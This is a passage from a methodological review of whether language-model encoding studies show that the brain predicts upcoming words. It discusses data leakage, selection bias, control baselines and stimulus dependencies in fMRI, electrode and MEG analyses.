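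Chang and colleagues attribute these lags to higher regions gradually accumulating information about phrases, sentences and longer passages. They do not think blood flow explains the lags, because the lags disappeared when people heard the words in scrambled order. The lags also did not appear in correlations between regions within the same person, where differences in blood flow should also show up.

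It is unclear how such lags would affect the forecast distance. On its own, a later response should make a region fit better with earlier words, which would shorten its apparent forecast distance. But the regression can also adjust for a lag by giving more weight to longer delays, and a given word can enter the model through either a longer delay or a different window. With lags of several seconds between regions, a 0.35-second difference in the best-fitting window is weak evidence about how far ahead each region predicts.

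### Regions that integrate more of the past

The regions with the longest forecast distances are broadly those that other studies had found to combine information over the longest stretches of the past. A region's temporal receptive window is the period over which earlier input can affect its response. *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008) first mapped these windows by playing silent films forwards, backwards, or cut into pieces and shuffled.

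Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, did the same with speech. They took a seven-minute story and shuffled its words, sentences or paragraphs, which lasted 0.7, 7.7 and 38 seconds on average. They also played the story backwards. For each version, they used fMRI recordings from 11 people and correlated each person's signal with the average of the others.

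Everyone who heard a given version heard the same sounds in the same order, so a region that responds only to the current sound should respond similarly in every listener, however badly the story is scrambled. A region that depends on whole sentences should respond similarly across listeners only when the sentences are intact. Early auditory areas responded consistently across listeners to every version, even the backward one. Areas further along the temporal lobe did so only when words or sentences were intact, parts of the parietal and frontal lobes only when whole paragraphs were intact, and the medial prefrontal cortex only for the complete story. When the story was scrambled, activity in these higher regions no longer followed the same course across listeners, though its overall level did not fall.

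None of these findings requires prediction, yet a long integration window could make a region appear to forecast further. Suppose that a region's activity mostly reflects the topic of the last half-minute. It then changes little in three seconds, so its activity at "cookies" closely resembles its activity eight words later. An ordinary response to the eighth word's context links that word's embedding to the later activity, and the resemblance links the embedding to the earlier activity as well:

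*y*ₙ ≈ *y*ₙ₊₈ ≈ *Wx*ₙ₊₈

Here *y*ₙ is the region's activity at word *n*, and *x*ₙ₊₈ is the embedding of the word eight places later. In a region whose activity changes with every sound, the first relation fails, and embeddings of distant words help much less. Regions with slower activity could therefore have longer forecast distances even if their activity summarised only past words.

Two other studies show that encoding models are sensitive to how much of the past a region integrates. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language*, reproduced the hierarchy that Lerner and colleagues had found, using 305 people who heard only normal stories. They scrambled the language model's input rather than the stories, and compared the model's activations with the brain's responses to normal speech. *Conversational content is organized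 across multiple timescales in the brain* varied how many seconds of preceding conversation went into each embedding. As the context grew longer, the fit to brain activity improved and then got worse. In that study, changing the amount of past information changed the score even though the model included no future words.

The integration account explains some regional differences better than others. According to *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, the areas that need whole paragraphs mostly lie outside the core language areas and resemble the default mode network. But the 0.9-word difference is between two regions usually counted as language areas. Lerner and colleagues list the inferior frontal gyrus among the regions that respond to longer passages, so the account could still apply to that difference, though less clearly than to the contrast between auditory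 cortex and, say, the medial prefrontal cortex.

The same regions could also both integrate over long periods and predict far ahead. Lerner and colleagues suggested that regions that accumulate information for longer might predict further ahead, and left the question to future studies. Some researchers have since looked for anticipation in people who watch the same film repeatedly. Caucheteux and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the higher regions "actively anticipate" language as well as integrating the past. But the forecast score alone can't establish this, because we would expect longer distances in those regions whether they anticipate language or only integrate the past.

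A region could also use a long stretch of the past to predict only the next word, so a hierarchy of regions that use increasingly long context is not evidence that those regions predict increasingly far ahead. Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021) studied this possibility in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, using networks that predict the next word in a story from context at five timescales.

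### What kind of information the future words supply

Caucheteux and colleagues also varied which GPT-2 layer supplied the embeddings, keeping the distance at eight words. Deeper layers depend more on context and less on the individual word. The layer with the highest forecast score was above 6 in associative areas, which combine information from several sources, and below 6 in lower areas such as Heschl's gyrus, the site of the primary auditory cortex. The best-scoring layers for Heschl's gyrus and the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, differed by 2.5.

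This difference is clearer than the one in distance. Random peaks across layers 0 to 12 would average 6, so noise would tend to bring the two kinds of region closer together rather than push them to opposite sides of 6. The result suggests that associative areas carry more contextual information than auditory ones. But they would do so whether they were predicting words or interpreting words already heard, so the layers can't show that the information is about the future.

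Recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface show a similar difference after words are heard. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, deeper layers fitted progressively later activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, the anterior superior temporal gyrus and the temporal pole. The middle of the superior temporal gyrus, close to the early auditory cortex, showed no clear order. Deep layers may fit higher regions better because those regions take longer to process a word's meaning in context.

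The researchers next separated grammar from meaning. For each word and its context, they generated ten alternative continuations with the same grammatical structure as the real one but different content. After "Great, your paper", for example, these might include "remains so true" and "appears so small". They averaged GPT-2's activations over the ten continuations to get a syntactic component, *X*_syn. What remained of the original activations was the semantic component:

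*X*_sem = *X* − *X*_syn

The semantic forecast score peaked at eight words ahead and involved mainly frontal and parietal areas. The syntactic score peaked at five words ahead and was more localised, in the superior temporal and left frontal areas.

Caucheteux and colleagues conclude that meaning, rather than grammar, drives the long-range forecasts, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than it may seem. Adding a distant syntactic window made the brain score worse than using none, which can happen when extra predictors carry too little information to justify fitting them. The researchers interpret this as showing no detectable long-range syntactic forecast in these data, which leaves open whether the brain makes one. The language itself could also produce the difference, since a story often stays on one topic for many sentences while grammatical roles change from word to word. A distant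 word therefore tends to share more of its meaning than its grammar with the current passage, whether or not the listener predicts anything.

### Training GPT-2 to predict further ahead

In the last experiment, the researchers changed GPT-2 instead of adding future words to the regression. They trained it further on Wikipedia with two objectives. The first was the usual next-word prediction. The second was to predict the layer-8 activations of an unmodified copy of GPT-2 for the word eight places ahead. The prediction only had to be closer to these activations than to the activations for 2,000 other words.

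They compared this model with one that was further trained only to predict the next word. Giving the two objectives equal weight raised brain scores by more than 2% on average in the inferior frontal gyrus and in the angular and supramarginal gyri of the parietal lobe. Scores did not improve significantly in auditory areas or other low-level regions.

This experiment avoids one weakness of the forecast window. When the researchers computed brain scores for the retrained models, they gave the models only the words up to the current one, so the real future words could not leak into the embeddings. The gain is much smaller than the 23% from the forecast window, but it is harder to explain as the brain's response to words the listener heard later.

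The cortex could appear to look ahead even if the listener predicts nothing. To predict the meaning of a word eight places ahead, a model has to keep track of whatever will still matter by then, such as the topic, the people involved and the direction of the argument. This could make its activations a better summary of the past, which would improve their fit to brain regions that integrate long passages. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes a more general explanation of this kind, in which language models fit brain data because training leads them to discover useful features of language, not because the brain is also trying to predict. The study tested 97 sets of embeddings, including some from systems trained to translate English into Chinese or German.

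A useful comparison would be a copy of GPT-2 trained to retain long-range information without predicting anything, for example by identifying which of several earlier passages belongs to the same story. If that copy improved the fit in frontal and parietal areas as much as a copy trained on long-range prediction, the improvement would not be particular evidence that the cortex predicts far ahead.

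## Making sure the analysis itself does not produce the score

The objections so far are about why brain activity is related to the coming words. But a brain score can also be high because of how the researcher divided the data, chose the electrodes or set the baseline. Mistakes in these choices can affect any brain score, including those unrelated to prediction, and can give a good score even to an embedding that contains no information about language.

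### Test data too close to the training data

Researchers compute brain scores on held-out data so that memorising the training data does not raise the score. This works only if the held-out data are new to the encoding model. Brain activity changes slowly, partly because blood flow is slow and partly because alertness drifts, so recordings from neighbouring moments are similar whatever the person was hearing. In a shuffled split, the researcher picks the held-out moments at random, and most of them have close neighbours in the training data. An embedding can then score highly just by encoding which moments were close together.

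In an invented example, someone reads four passages of three sentences each, and the scanner records one number per sentence. The "embedding" of a sentence is only a label for its passage. The researcher holds out the middle sentence of each passage and fits a regression to the rest, so the regression predicts each middle sentence's number as the average of the other two in its passage.

| Passage | First sentence | Last sentence | Prediction for middle | Recorded for middle |
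|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.90, even though the embedding does not contain a single word. The person may have been more alert during passage A than during passage D. If the researcher instead uses a contiguous split and holds out all of passages C and D, the regression is not trained on those two labels. It therefore makes the same prediction for all six sentences, and the score is zero.

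Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) ran essentially this test on real recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They reanalysed three datasets behind an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. In one, ten people read short passages in a scanner; in another, five patients with electrodes read 52 sentences word by word; and in the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The 2021 study used shuffled splits and reported that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, explained all the explainable variance in one dataset, and that models better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores.

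Hadidi and colleagues built a comparison model based only on which recordings were close together. It gives each sentence, word or scan its own number, then smooths these numbers so that neighbours within a passage, sentence or story have similar values. With shuffled splits, this model did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the electrode data and nearly 100% in the story data. With contiguous splits, the comparison model scored zero, as its design guarantees, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

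Some of what the rival captured may still be a response to language, since sentences from one passage also resemble each other in topic. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a shuffled split cannot separate that response from the rest of what the rival captured.

Shuffling raises some scores more than others, so it can change how models compare. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the scores from the two kinds of split correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations for a sentence. With contiguous splits, brain score also no longer correlated significantly with next-word prediction across the 34 contextual models in any of the three datasets.

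In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, Nastase (2025), a co-author of the podcast study, agrees that shuffled splits undermine the 2021 results but worries that readers will dismiss encoding models altogether. Nastase lists many papers that used contiguous splits, including the forecast-window study by Caucheteux and colleagues. Hadidi and colleagues similarly report in the published version that, of the 28 studies they checked on other datasets, only one used shuffled splits. Nastase also points out that larger studies with natural stories do find the correlation with next-word prediction.

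The review also lists the podcast study among the studies that held out contiguous blocks, although Goldstein and colleagues describe choosing the held-out words at random. The choice seems to matter little here, because the score before word onset hardly changed when a later reanalysis separated the data in time.

Leakage can also happen before the split. Nastase noticed that the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues had standardised the predictors over the whole dataset, so the test data affected the training values. The published version uses the mean and spread of the training data alone. Contextual embeddings can cause a similar problem, because the embedding of the first test word contains information about the training words before it unless the researcher resets the context at the boundary. Studies that add future words should also leave a gap between the two sets, so that the windows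 of the last training words don't include test words.

Stricter tests hold out whole stories, other listeners, or every occurrence of certain words. Even these tests don't remove the statistical structure of language. Antonello (2026) notes in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that this structure may make the brain appear to encode future words.

### Position and word rate

With the splits corrected, Hadidi and colleagues tested another simple baseline, which contains only a sentence's or word's position and, for the two scanner datasets, the number of words per sentence or scan. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the story data. In the passage data, the baseline was not enough alone, but adding GloVe embeddings brought the share to over 85%.

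Position is an awkward confound because it may reflect real language processing. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence, which the original researchers interpreted as the brain gradually building meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the brain responds to position or to content that changes with position. Either way, position could affect claims about upcoming words, because a word's place in the sentence helps predict what kind of word comes next. If activity also depends on that place, a regression can link the activity to the next word without any pre-activation. Position and word rate are easy to include as controls, and many fMRI studies have included word rate since 2016.

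### Picking the best electrodes and layers

Researchers often compute scores for every layer of a language model and report the best one. If they choose that layer using the same test data they report, they partly select for luck. Suppose the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL had no relation to the brain, and their scores were independent noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best layer would still score about 0.045 on average. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so the real inflation should be smaller, but it grows with the number of options.

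To match the 2021 study, Hadidi and colleagues used the test data to choose the best layer. They also chose the best of 48 degrees of blurring for the rival model, to keep the comparison fair. They then repeated the selection on separate validation data and got nearly identical results.

The same circularity arises with electrodes. A researcher who keeps only the electrodes with high scores, and then reports their average score on the same data, will overstate the effect. Goldstein and colleagues selected their 160 electrodes by the highest score at any lag and then averaged over those electrodes, apparently on the same recording. This probably inflates the curve most near its peak, just after word onset, and much less at 800 ms before the word. Choosing the electrodes on one half of the story and reporting scores for the other half would remove the doubt. (Choosing them with a separate task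 is another solution, though Nastase suspects that the task used for these three datasets happened to pick regions that favour simple models.)

### Multiple comparisons and chance levels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some of its voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, responded "significantly" to the emotional content. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is nothing to find, and a brain scan involves thousands of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story as a warning for research on neural networks.

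An analysis like the podcast study's has the same problem. Testing 1,339 electrodes at 161 lags takes 215,579 tests, and about 10,800 of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Because activity at neighbouring lags is similar, the false positives would come in runs, and a run of significant lags before word onset looks much like a real effect. The scrambling test that Goldstein and colleagues used to select electrodes accounts for all the lags at once, because it compares only each electrode's highest score. Another common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

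Both remedies need a realistic chance level. Randomly reordering the recorded values destroys the slow drift in the signal as well as its relation to the words, so the scrambled data are too easy to beat. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, use circular shifts instead. They slide the whole recording along by some amount and move the part that runs off the end to the beginning. The recording keeps its slow fluctuations but no longer lines up with the words. Repeating this *B* times gives a p-value:

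*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1)

Here *b* is the number of shifted recordings that score at least as high as the real one. With 20 shifts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is barely low enough for a single test and far too high for thousands.

### Unequal numbers of predictors

A layer of GPT-2 XL gives 1,600 numbers per word, while the GloVe embeddings in the podcast study have 50. Larger embeddings have an advantage because they can carry more incidental information, such as position. But a regression with more predictors than data points can fit the training data perfectly and then fail on new data, and the larger of the two passage experiments had only 384 sentences. The 2021 study used regression without a penalty on large weights. When Hadidi and colleagues added the penalty, GPT-2 XL's scores on contiguous splits went up.

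When two embeddings differ in size, either could get the higher brain score for reasons unrelated to its content. One remedy is banded ridge regression, which gives each set of predictors its own penalty so that a large set does not obscure the effect of a small one. Another is to compress both embeddings to the same size, as Caucheteux and colleagues did with principal component analysis.

Paris and Finn found that the combinations of numbers that vary most are not the ones that best predict brain activity. By searching directly for the best predictors, they recovered the full brain score with 1–3% of the original dimensions, about 20 in the podcast recordings. Matching that score typically took hundreds of principal components. This makes it more likely that the 20 components in the forecast-window study left out details that the window then restored, although restoring lost details cannot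 explain why the gain was slightly larger without compression.

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that correlations between model activations and fMRI responses survive dimensionality reduction, so the large size of embeddings does not explain every such correlation. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language.

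### Good features without prediction

Even when a study avoids all these errors, finding that models which predict words better also fit the brain better does not show that the brain predicts words too. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth replicated the correlation and showed why it does not support that conclusion.

They used fMRI recordings from five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. For each of their 97 sets of embeddings, they measured the brain score and how well a linear regression could predict the next word from the embedding. The two measures correlated at 0.847.

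They then measured how generally useful each set was. They compressed GloVe embeddings to the 20 numbers most useful for reconstructing a given set, and tested how well those numbers could reconstruct each of the other sets. Fixing the number at 20 kept large embeddings from scoring higher just because of their size. This measure of generality also correlated strongly with the brain score. So did a measure of how well the numbers reconstructed embeddings from a system that translates English into German. That correlation is not a reason to think the listeners were translating the stories into German. These results support their feature account of the fit between models and brains, in which predicting words is only one of several ways to discover useful features.

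Antonello and Huth also compared layers within a model. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, yet they explained less than the middle layers did in nearly every patch of language-responsive cortex. If a shared goal of prediction explained the fit, we would expect the last layers to explain more. I think this argument is weaker than the first, because a brain might predict meanings rather than exact words, and the last layers of a language model specialise in exact words. Antonello and Huth say that the brain may well do predictive coding, and that they object to this kind of evidence for it.

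The feature account explains why language models have high brain scores in general. Explaining a score for activity recorded before a word begins also requires that the word's features be related to those of the words before it.

### Comparing language models with matched controls

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) combines many of these precautions. It covers eight fairly small language models and three datasets: the podcast recordings, electrode recordings from people watching films (Brain Treebank), and MEG recordings of people listening to stories (MEG-MASC). It holds out blocks of time and compares each language model with several controls, including random numbers with the same dimensions, others that drift at the same rate, circularly shifted features, and the model's own features with the words in a different order.

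Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity, 67 met the criterion for beating the controls: 38 in Brain Treebank, 29 in the podcast data and none in MEG-MASC. Averaged over participants, the language models scored below the strongest control in all three datasets, by 0.067 in Brain Treebank, 0.063 in MEG-MASC and 0.044 in the podcast data.

These averages make language models look worse than they are. The strongest control is the best of several, so noise pushes its score up, just as it does for the best of 48 layers. A language model exactly as good as each control would, on average, score below the best of them. Comparisons with one kind of control at a time avoid this problem, but they were not encouraging either. Of the five that Jia displays, four were at or below zero and the fifth was 0.0023 above it.

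A bigger difficulty is that the analysis barely detected the language models. Their average score in the podcast data was 0.003, and the uncertainty interval included zero. Jia checked the method by adding an artificial signal to simulated data. It reliably found strong signals, but the strength scale does not correspond to the size of real brain effects. The podcast and film analyses also used broad windows covering the second after word onset. The study is a good model of which controls to run, but it is weak evidence for or against pre-activation.

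### The same checks for probes

A probe trained to read a property of words from a network's activations may use the activations only to identify each word, having learned from its training examples which property goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 options, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same list, so "monkeys" might always be labelled a preposition. No network can have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label.

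A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Their accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the second probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the one with a hidden layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents this comparison as a baseline for probes.

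Control tasks have been criticized. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task which gives "love" the same label everywhere is unlike real language, where it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on the control task even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Activations usually identify the current word, which is most of the information the control task needs.

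A researcher can instead shuffle labels between texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks that track a changing quantity, such as whether a count is odd or even. It gives each sequence another sequence's full series of labels, which preserves how the labels change over time. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Keeping the series intact also matters when probing for upcoming words, because neighbouring positions often share the same target.

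An untrained network provides another baseline. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on BERT, an older Google model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and compared them with probes on 100 copies whose weights had been randomly reset. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. When the probes predicted word types instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

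The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A third experiment shows this more directly by keeping the trained embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomising only the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than that by the end of the network, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this difference to the model's own processing.

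Brain studies need the same caution. The 2021 study found surprisingly high brain scores for untrained networks and concluded that their architecture might be inherently brain-like. But Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained in the brain data.

Data for a probe also has to be split correctly into training and test sets. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has chosen "rabbit" before it writes the second line of a couplet, and collects activations at ten positions in each of 100 couplets. If a random 20% of the activations go into the test set, almost every test activation will come from a couplet that is also in the training set. The chance that a given one will not is about one in two million. The probe can then learn that activations with traces of "grab it" have the label "rabbit", and use this to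 label test activations correctly without detecting any plan.

Holding out complete couplets prevents this only if no other couplet ends its first line with "grab it". If the researcher generated the prompts from a few templates, each template and each rhyme cue also has to stay on one side of the split. A probe that chooses from a fixed list cannot predict a word that never appeared in its training data, so the researcher needs either several differently worded couplets for each target word or a probe that outputs an embedding and can be tested on new words.

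## Comparing the brain with systems that cannot predict

Researchers can avoid the errors described so far by splitting their data properly and choosing realistic chance levels. These steps can't remove stimulus dependencies, because the statistical relations between neighbouring words are part of the language. Schönmann and colleagues therefore tested what these dependencies produce on their own. They ran the podcast study's analysis on new brain recordings, then on the embeddings of the words in the story, and then on the sound recording of the story. They call the embeddings and the sound recording passive control systems, because they carry the stimulus but cannot predict anything. If a passive control system gives the same results as the brain, those results are not evidence that the brain predicts.

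They looked for pre-onset encoding and a predictability advantage, two results that researchers have taken as signs of prediction. A predictability advantage means that the score before word onset is higher for words that are easy to predict from context than for other words.

### The brain recordings

The recordings come from two public MEG datasets. *A 10-hour within-participant magnetoencephalography narrative dataset to test models of language comprehension* supplied the larger one, in which three people each listened to ten Sherlock Holmes stories over about ten hours. Each person wore a custom-made head cast to keep still and heard 85,719 words, about 17 times as many as in the podcast. The other dataset, MEG-MASC, comes from *Introducing MEG-MASC a high-quality magneto-encephalography dataset for evaluating natural speech processing* (Gwilliams, Flick and colleagues, 2023). Schönmann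 and colleagues used about an hour of listening, or 7,745 words, from each of its 27 participants.

The researchers used GPT-2, GloVe and arbitrary embeddings. For the Holmes recordings, they kept the sites that scored well after word onset, so the selection could not favour high scores before onset.

Pre-onset encoding appeared in both datasets. In the Holmes recordings it appeared for all three listeners and all three kinds of embedding, with GPT-2 scoring highest and arbitrary embeddings lowest.

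Schönmann and colleagues tested for a predictability advantage using only GloVe embeddings, and counted a word as predictable if it was GPT-2 XL's top prediction. All three Holmes listeners showed the advantage. In the first listener, it began 575 ms before word onset and averaged 0.004, or 17% of the score for unpredictable words. The corresponding percentages for the other two were 25% and 46%. The amount of data can't explain the advantage, because there were fewer predictable words (30,598) than unpredictable ones (55,129), and a regression usually does better with more data. The 27 listeners in the other dataset showed no advantage.

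### Word embeddings in place of the brain

For the first control, the researchers replaced the brain activity at each moment with the embedding of the word that the narrator was saying. In the sentence "You know my methods, Watson", for example, the "recording" contains the embedding of "know" while the narrator is saying "know". When "methods" is the current word, the regression has to predict the embedding of "know" from the embedding of "methods".

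It did so better than chance with GloVe embeddings, and even with arbitrary ones, which still identify each word. With GloVe, it also did better when the current word was predictable, so this control showed both supposed signs of prediction. The results were the same for the MEG-MASC stories and the original podcast. The researchers also ran the analysis with GPT-2's embeddings, but these are not a passive control because GPT-2 does predict the next word.

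This control shows that the text contains the right kind of dependencies. However, it predicts embeddings from embeddings, whereas a brain study uses embeddings to predict brain activity, a very different kind of signal. The dependencies might be too weak to detect there.

### The sound recording in place of the brain

The second control includes that step. Schönmann and colleagues described the sound of each spoken word by its average energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. They used these nine numbers in place of the brain activity and tried to predict them from the embeddings of later words. This comparison is particularly relevant because the listeners heard the sound, so their brain activity must carry some of the same information.

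The embeddings predicted the sound before word onset in the Holmes stories, in MEG-MASC and in the podcast. This is possible because a noun often follows "the" or "a", which speakers usually say quietly and quickly. A regression can therefore learn that if the current word is a noun such as "monkeys", the sound just before it was probably weak.

The predictability advantage also appeared in the sound of the Holmes stories and the podcast. The researchers had to adjust the podcast comparison because nouns, verbs and other content words made up 52% of the words before predictable words, but only 45% of those before unpredictable ones. Content words sound different from words like "the" and "of", so this imbalance could distort the result. The researchers therefore drew smaller samples in which the two groups had similar proportions of each type of word. Each sample contained 857 predictable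 and 792 unpredictable words, and they repeated the draw 100 times.

Goldstein and colleagues describe no such matching in their analysis of the patients' brain activity, so the podcast's sound and the brain recordings went through slightly different analyses. The sound still shows that a predictability advantage can arise without prediction. The difference doesn't affect the finding of pre-onset encoding in the sound, because that analysis didn't split the words into groups.

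### What happened with computer-generated speech

Gwilliams and colleagues generated the speech in MEG-MASC with the text-to-speech program on a Mac, whereas humans read the other stimuli aloud. To weaken the relation between the language and its sound, they changed the voice and speed every 5 to 20 sentences, using three voices and speeds from 145 to 205 words per minute. They also varied the silences between sentences from zero to one second.

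With this computer-read speech, the predictability advantage was missing from both the sound and the brain activity. But it was still present in the embeddings of the same stories, so some words were still easier to predict from the text than others. If listeners' predictions had produced the advantage in the Holmes recordings, we would expect at least some of it to remain when a computer reads the story. Schönmann and colleagues see the match between brain and sound as support for their view that stimulus dependencies drive both results.

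The match is suggestive, but the advantage may be missing from the brain recordings and from the sound for unrelated reasons. Each MEG-MASC listener supplied less than a tenth as much data as a Holmes listener, with only about 2,100 predictable words, so an effect as small as 0.004 would be hard to detect. Schönmann and colleagues also suspect that the changing voices made it harder for people to concentrate.

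The sound measurements were also poorer. The researchers report that they lacked the end time of each word, so they measured its sound up to the start of the next word, including any silence in between. Gwilliams and colleagues say that their dataset marks where words end, so researchers should be able to repeat the analysis with better measurements. If the advantage then appeared in the sound but still not in the brain, the two results would no longer match.

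### How a score can arise without prediction

The mechanism is easiest to see when a single number describes each word. Let *x*ₜ be that number for word *t*, and let *y*ₜ be the brain activity while the listener hears the word. Scale both so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Suppose that the activity depends only on the current word and on noise:

*y*ₜ = 0.15 *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ

The noise *e*ₜ is unrelated to any word. This listener predicts nothing, because no later word appears in the equation. The correlation between the activity and the current word is 0.15, the peak score that Schönmann and colleagues measured after word onset in their first Holmes listener.

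Now suppose that neighbouring words correlate at 0.3. This figure is illustrative. The correlation between the activity and the next word is then:

corr(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁) = 0.15 × corr(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁) = 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045

An encoding model that predicts the activity from the next word will therefore get a brain score of about 0.045, even though the listener has no idea what the next word will be. (The paper also uses 0.045 as a cut-off for choosing recording sites in this listener. That is a coincidence.)

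A score of 0.045 would be highly significant in a dataset of this size. If the 85,719 words were independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of only about 0.003. The true standard deviation is larger because brain activity changes slowly, but a weak dependency can still easily pass a significance test. Statistical significance before word onset therefore does little to distinguish prediction from stimulus dependencies.

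The same calculation gives a score that rises as the word approaches. If each word is directly related only to its neighbours, words two places apart correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the activity correlates with the word two places ahead at 0.15 × 0.09 = 0.0135. A plot of these scores would climb towards word onset, as if the listener were becoming more sure of the word.

It can also give a predictability advantage, because predictable words tend to be more closely related to the words before them. If the correlation between neighbours were 0.35 for predictable words and 0.30 for the others, the scores would be 0.0525 and 0.045, the same 17% difference as in the first listener. These correlations are also illustrative, and they show only that a modest difference in the text would be enough to produce the advantage.

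### Why the usual corrections fail

If the relation between neighbouring words is the problem, the obvious solution is to remove it before running the analysis. Schönmann and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the sound recording. A recording cannot predict words, so any encoding that remains before a word's onset cannot be prediction.

They first removed repeated word pairs, as Goldstein and colleagues had done, which left 43,670 of the 85,719 words in the Holmes stories. The sound still showed pre-onset encoding with arbitrary embeddings, and its scores hardly changed. The brain score fell but stayed above chance. This difference is probably not meaningful, because the brain signal is noisier and losing half the data therefore harms its score more.

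The other correction, residualisation, removed from each word's embedding whatever the previous word's embedding could linearly predict. In "You know my methods", for example, it removed from "know" whatever "You" could predict. Afterwards, the embeddings of later words no longer predicted those of earlier ones, but the residualised embeddings still predicted the sound before word onset. The predictability advantage also remained in the Holmes stories and the podcast.

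The one-number case shows how this can happen. Residualising the next word gives:

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ₊₁ − 0.3 *x*ₜ

The correlation between *r*ₜ₊₁ and *x*ₜ is zero. If brain activity carried nothing about the current word except *x*ₜ, the false score would disappear and residualisation would have solved the problem. But brain activity carries other things too. Suppose that it also reflects how loudly the speaker says the current word, *z*ₜ:

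*y*ₜ = 0.15 *x*ₜ + 0.15 *z*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Suppose also that loudness is unrelated to *x*ₜ but correlates at 0.2 with the residual of the next word. Then:

corr(*y*ₜ, *r*ₜ₊₁) = 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

The score before onset reappears, even though the listener still predicts nothing. The 0.2 and the loudness weight of 0.15 are illustrative.

A word's loudness or pronunciation can easily be related to the next word even when the word's own embedding doesn't capture it. Many English speakers say "thee" in "the animals" but "thuh" in "the monkeys". The GloVe embedding of "the" is identical in both phrases, so subtracting what it predicts cannot remove this difference. The residualised embedding of "animals" still identifies the word, and a regression trained on several instances of "animals" can learn which sound tends to come before it. Schönmann and colleagues similarly point out that the regression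 can link the embedding of "Holmes" to the sound of "Sherlock" even after residualisation.

Residualisation would work if everything the brain encodes about a word were a linear function of that word's embedding. There is no reason to expect this, because embeddings summarise how people use words in text, while the brain also responds to pitch, loudness, rhythm and the speaker's voice.

The stricter control in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, which removed the influence of eight preceding words, also doesn't rule out dependencies between the embeddings and other properties of the earlier words that brain activity also reflects. Schönmann and colleagues removed the influence of only one preceding word when they tested the sound, so we don't know how much of the sound's score would remain if they removed the influence of eight.

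### Whether learning the dependencies is itself prediction

In the peer reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asked why stimulus dependencies should be different from prediction at all. People learn the statistics of their language, and prediction arguably means being sensitive to those statistics and anticipating the most likely next word.

Schönmann and colleagues replied that a system can represent the stimulus without predicting anything from it, as a spectrogram of the audio does. The regression's weights, rather than the recording of "Sherlock", contain the information that "Holmes" usually follows. The researcher fitted those weights using the whole story, including the words that came later.

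The reviewer is right that a listener who has learned the dependencies and uses them to anticipate words is predicting, but we cannot tell from pre-onset encoding whether a listener has learned them. Someone who knows no English should also show pre-onset encoding when listening to the Holmes stories, because their auditory cortex would still track the sound, but they could not expect "Holmes" after "Sherlock", at least not at first.

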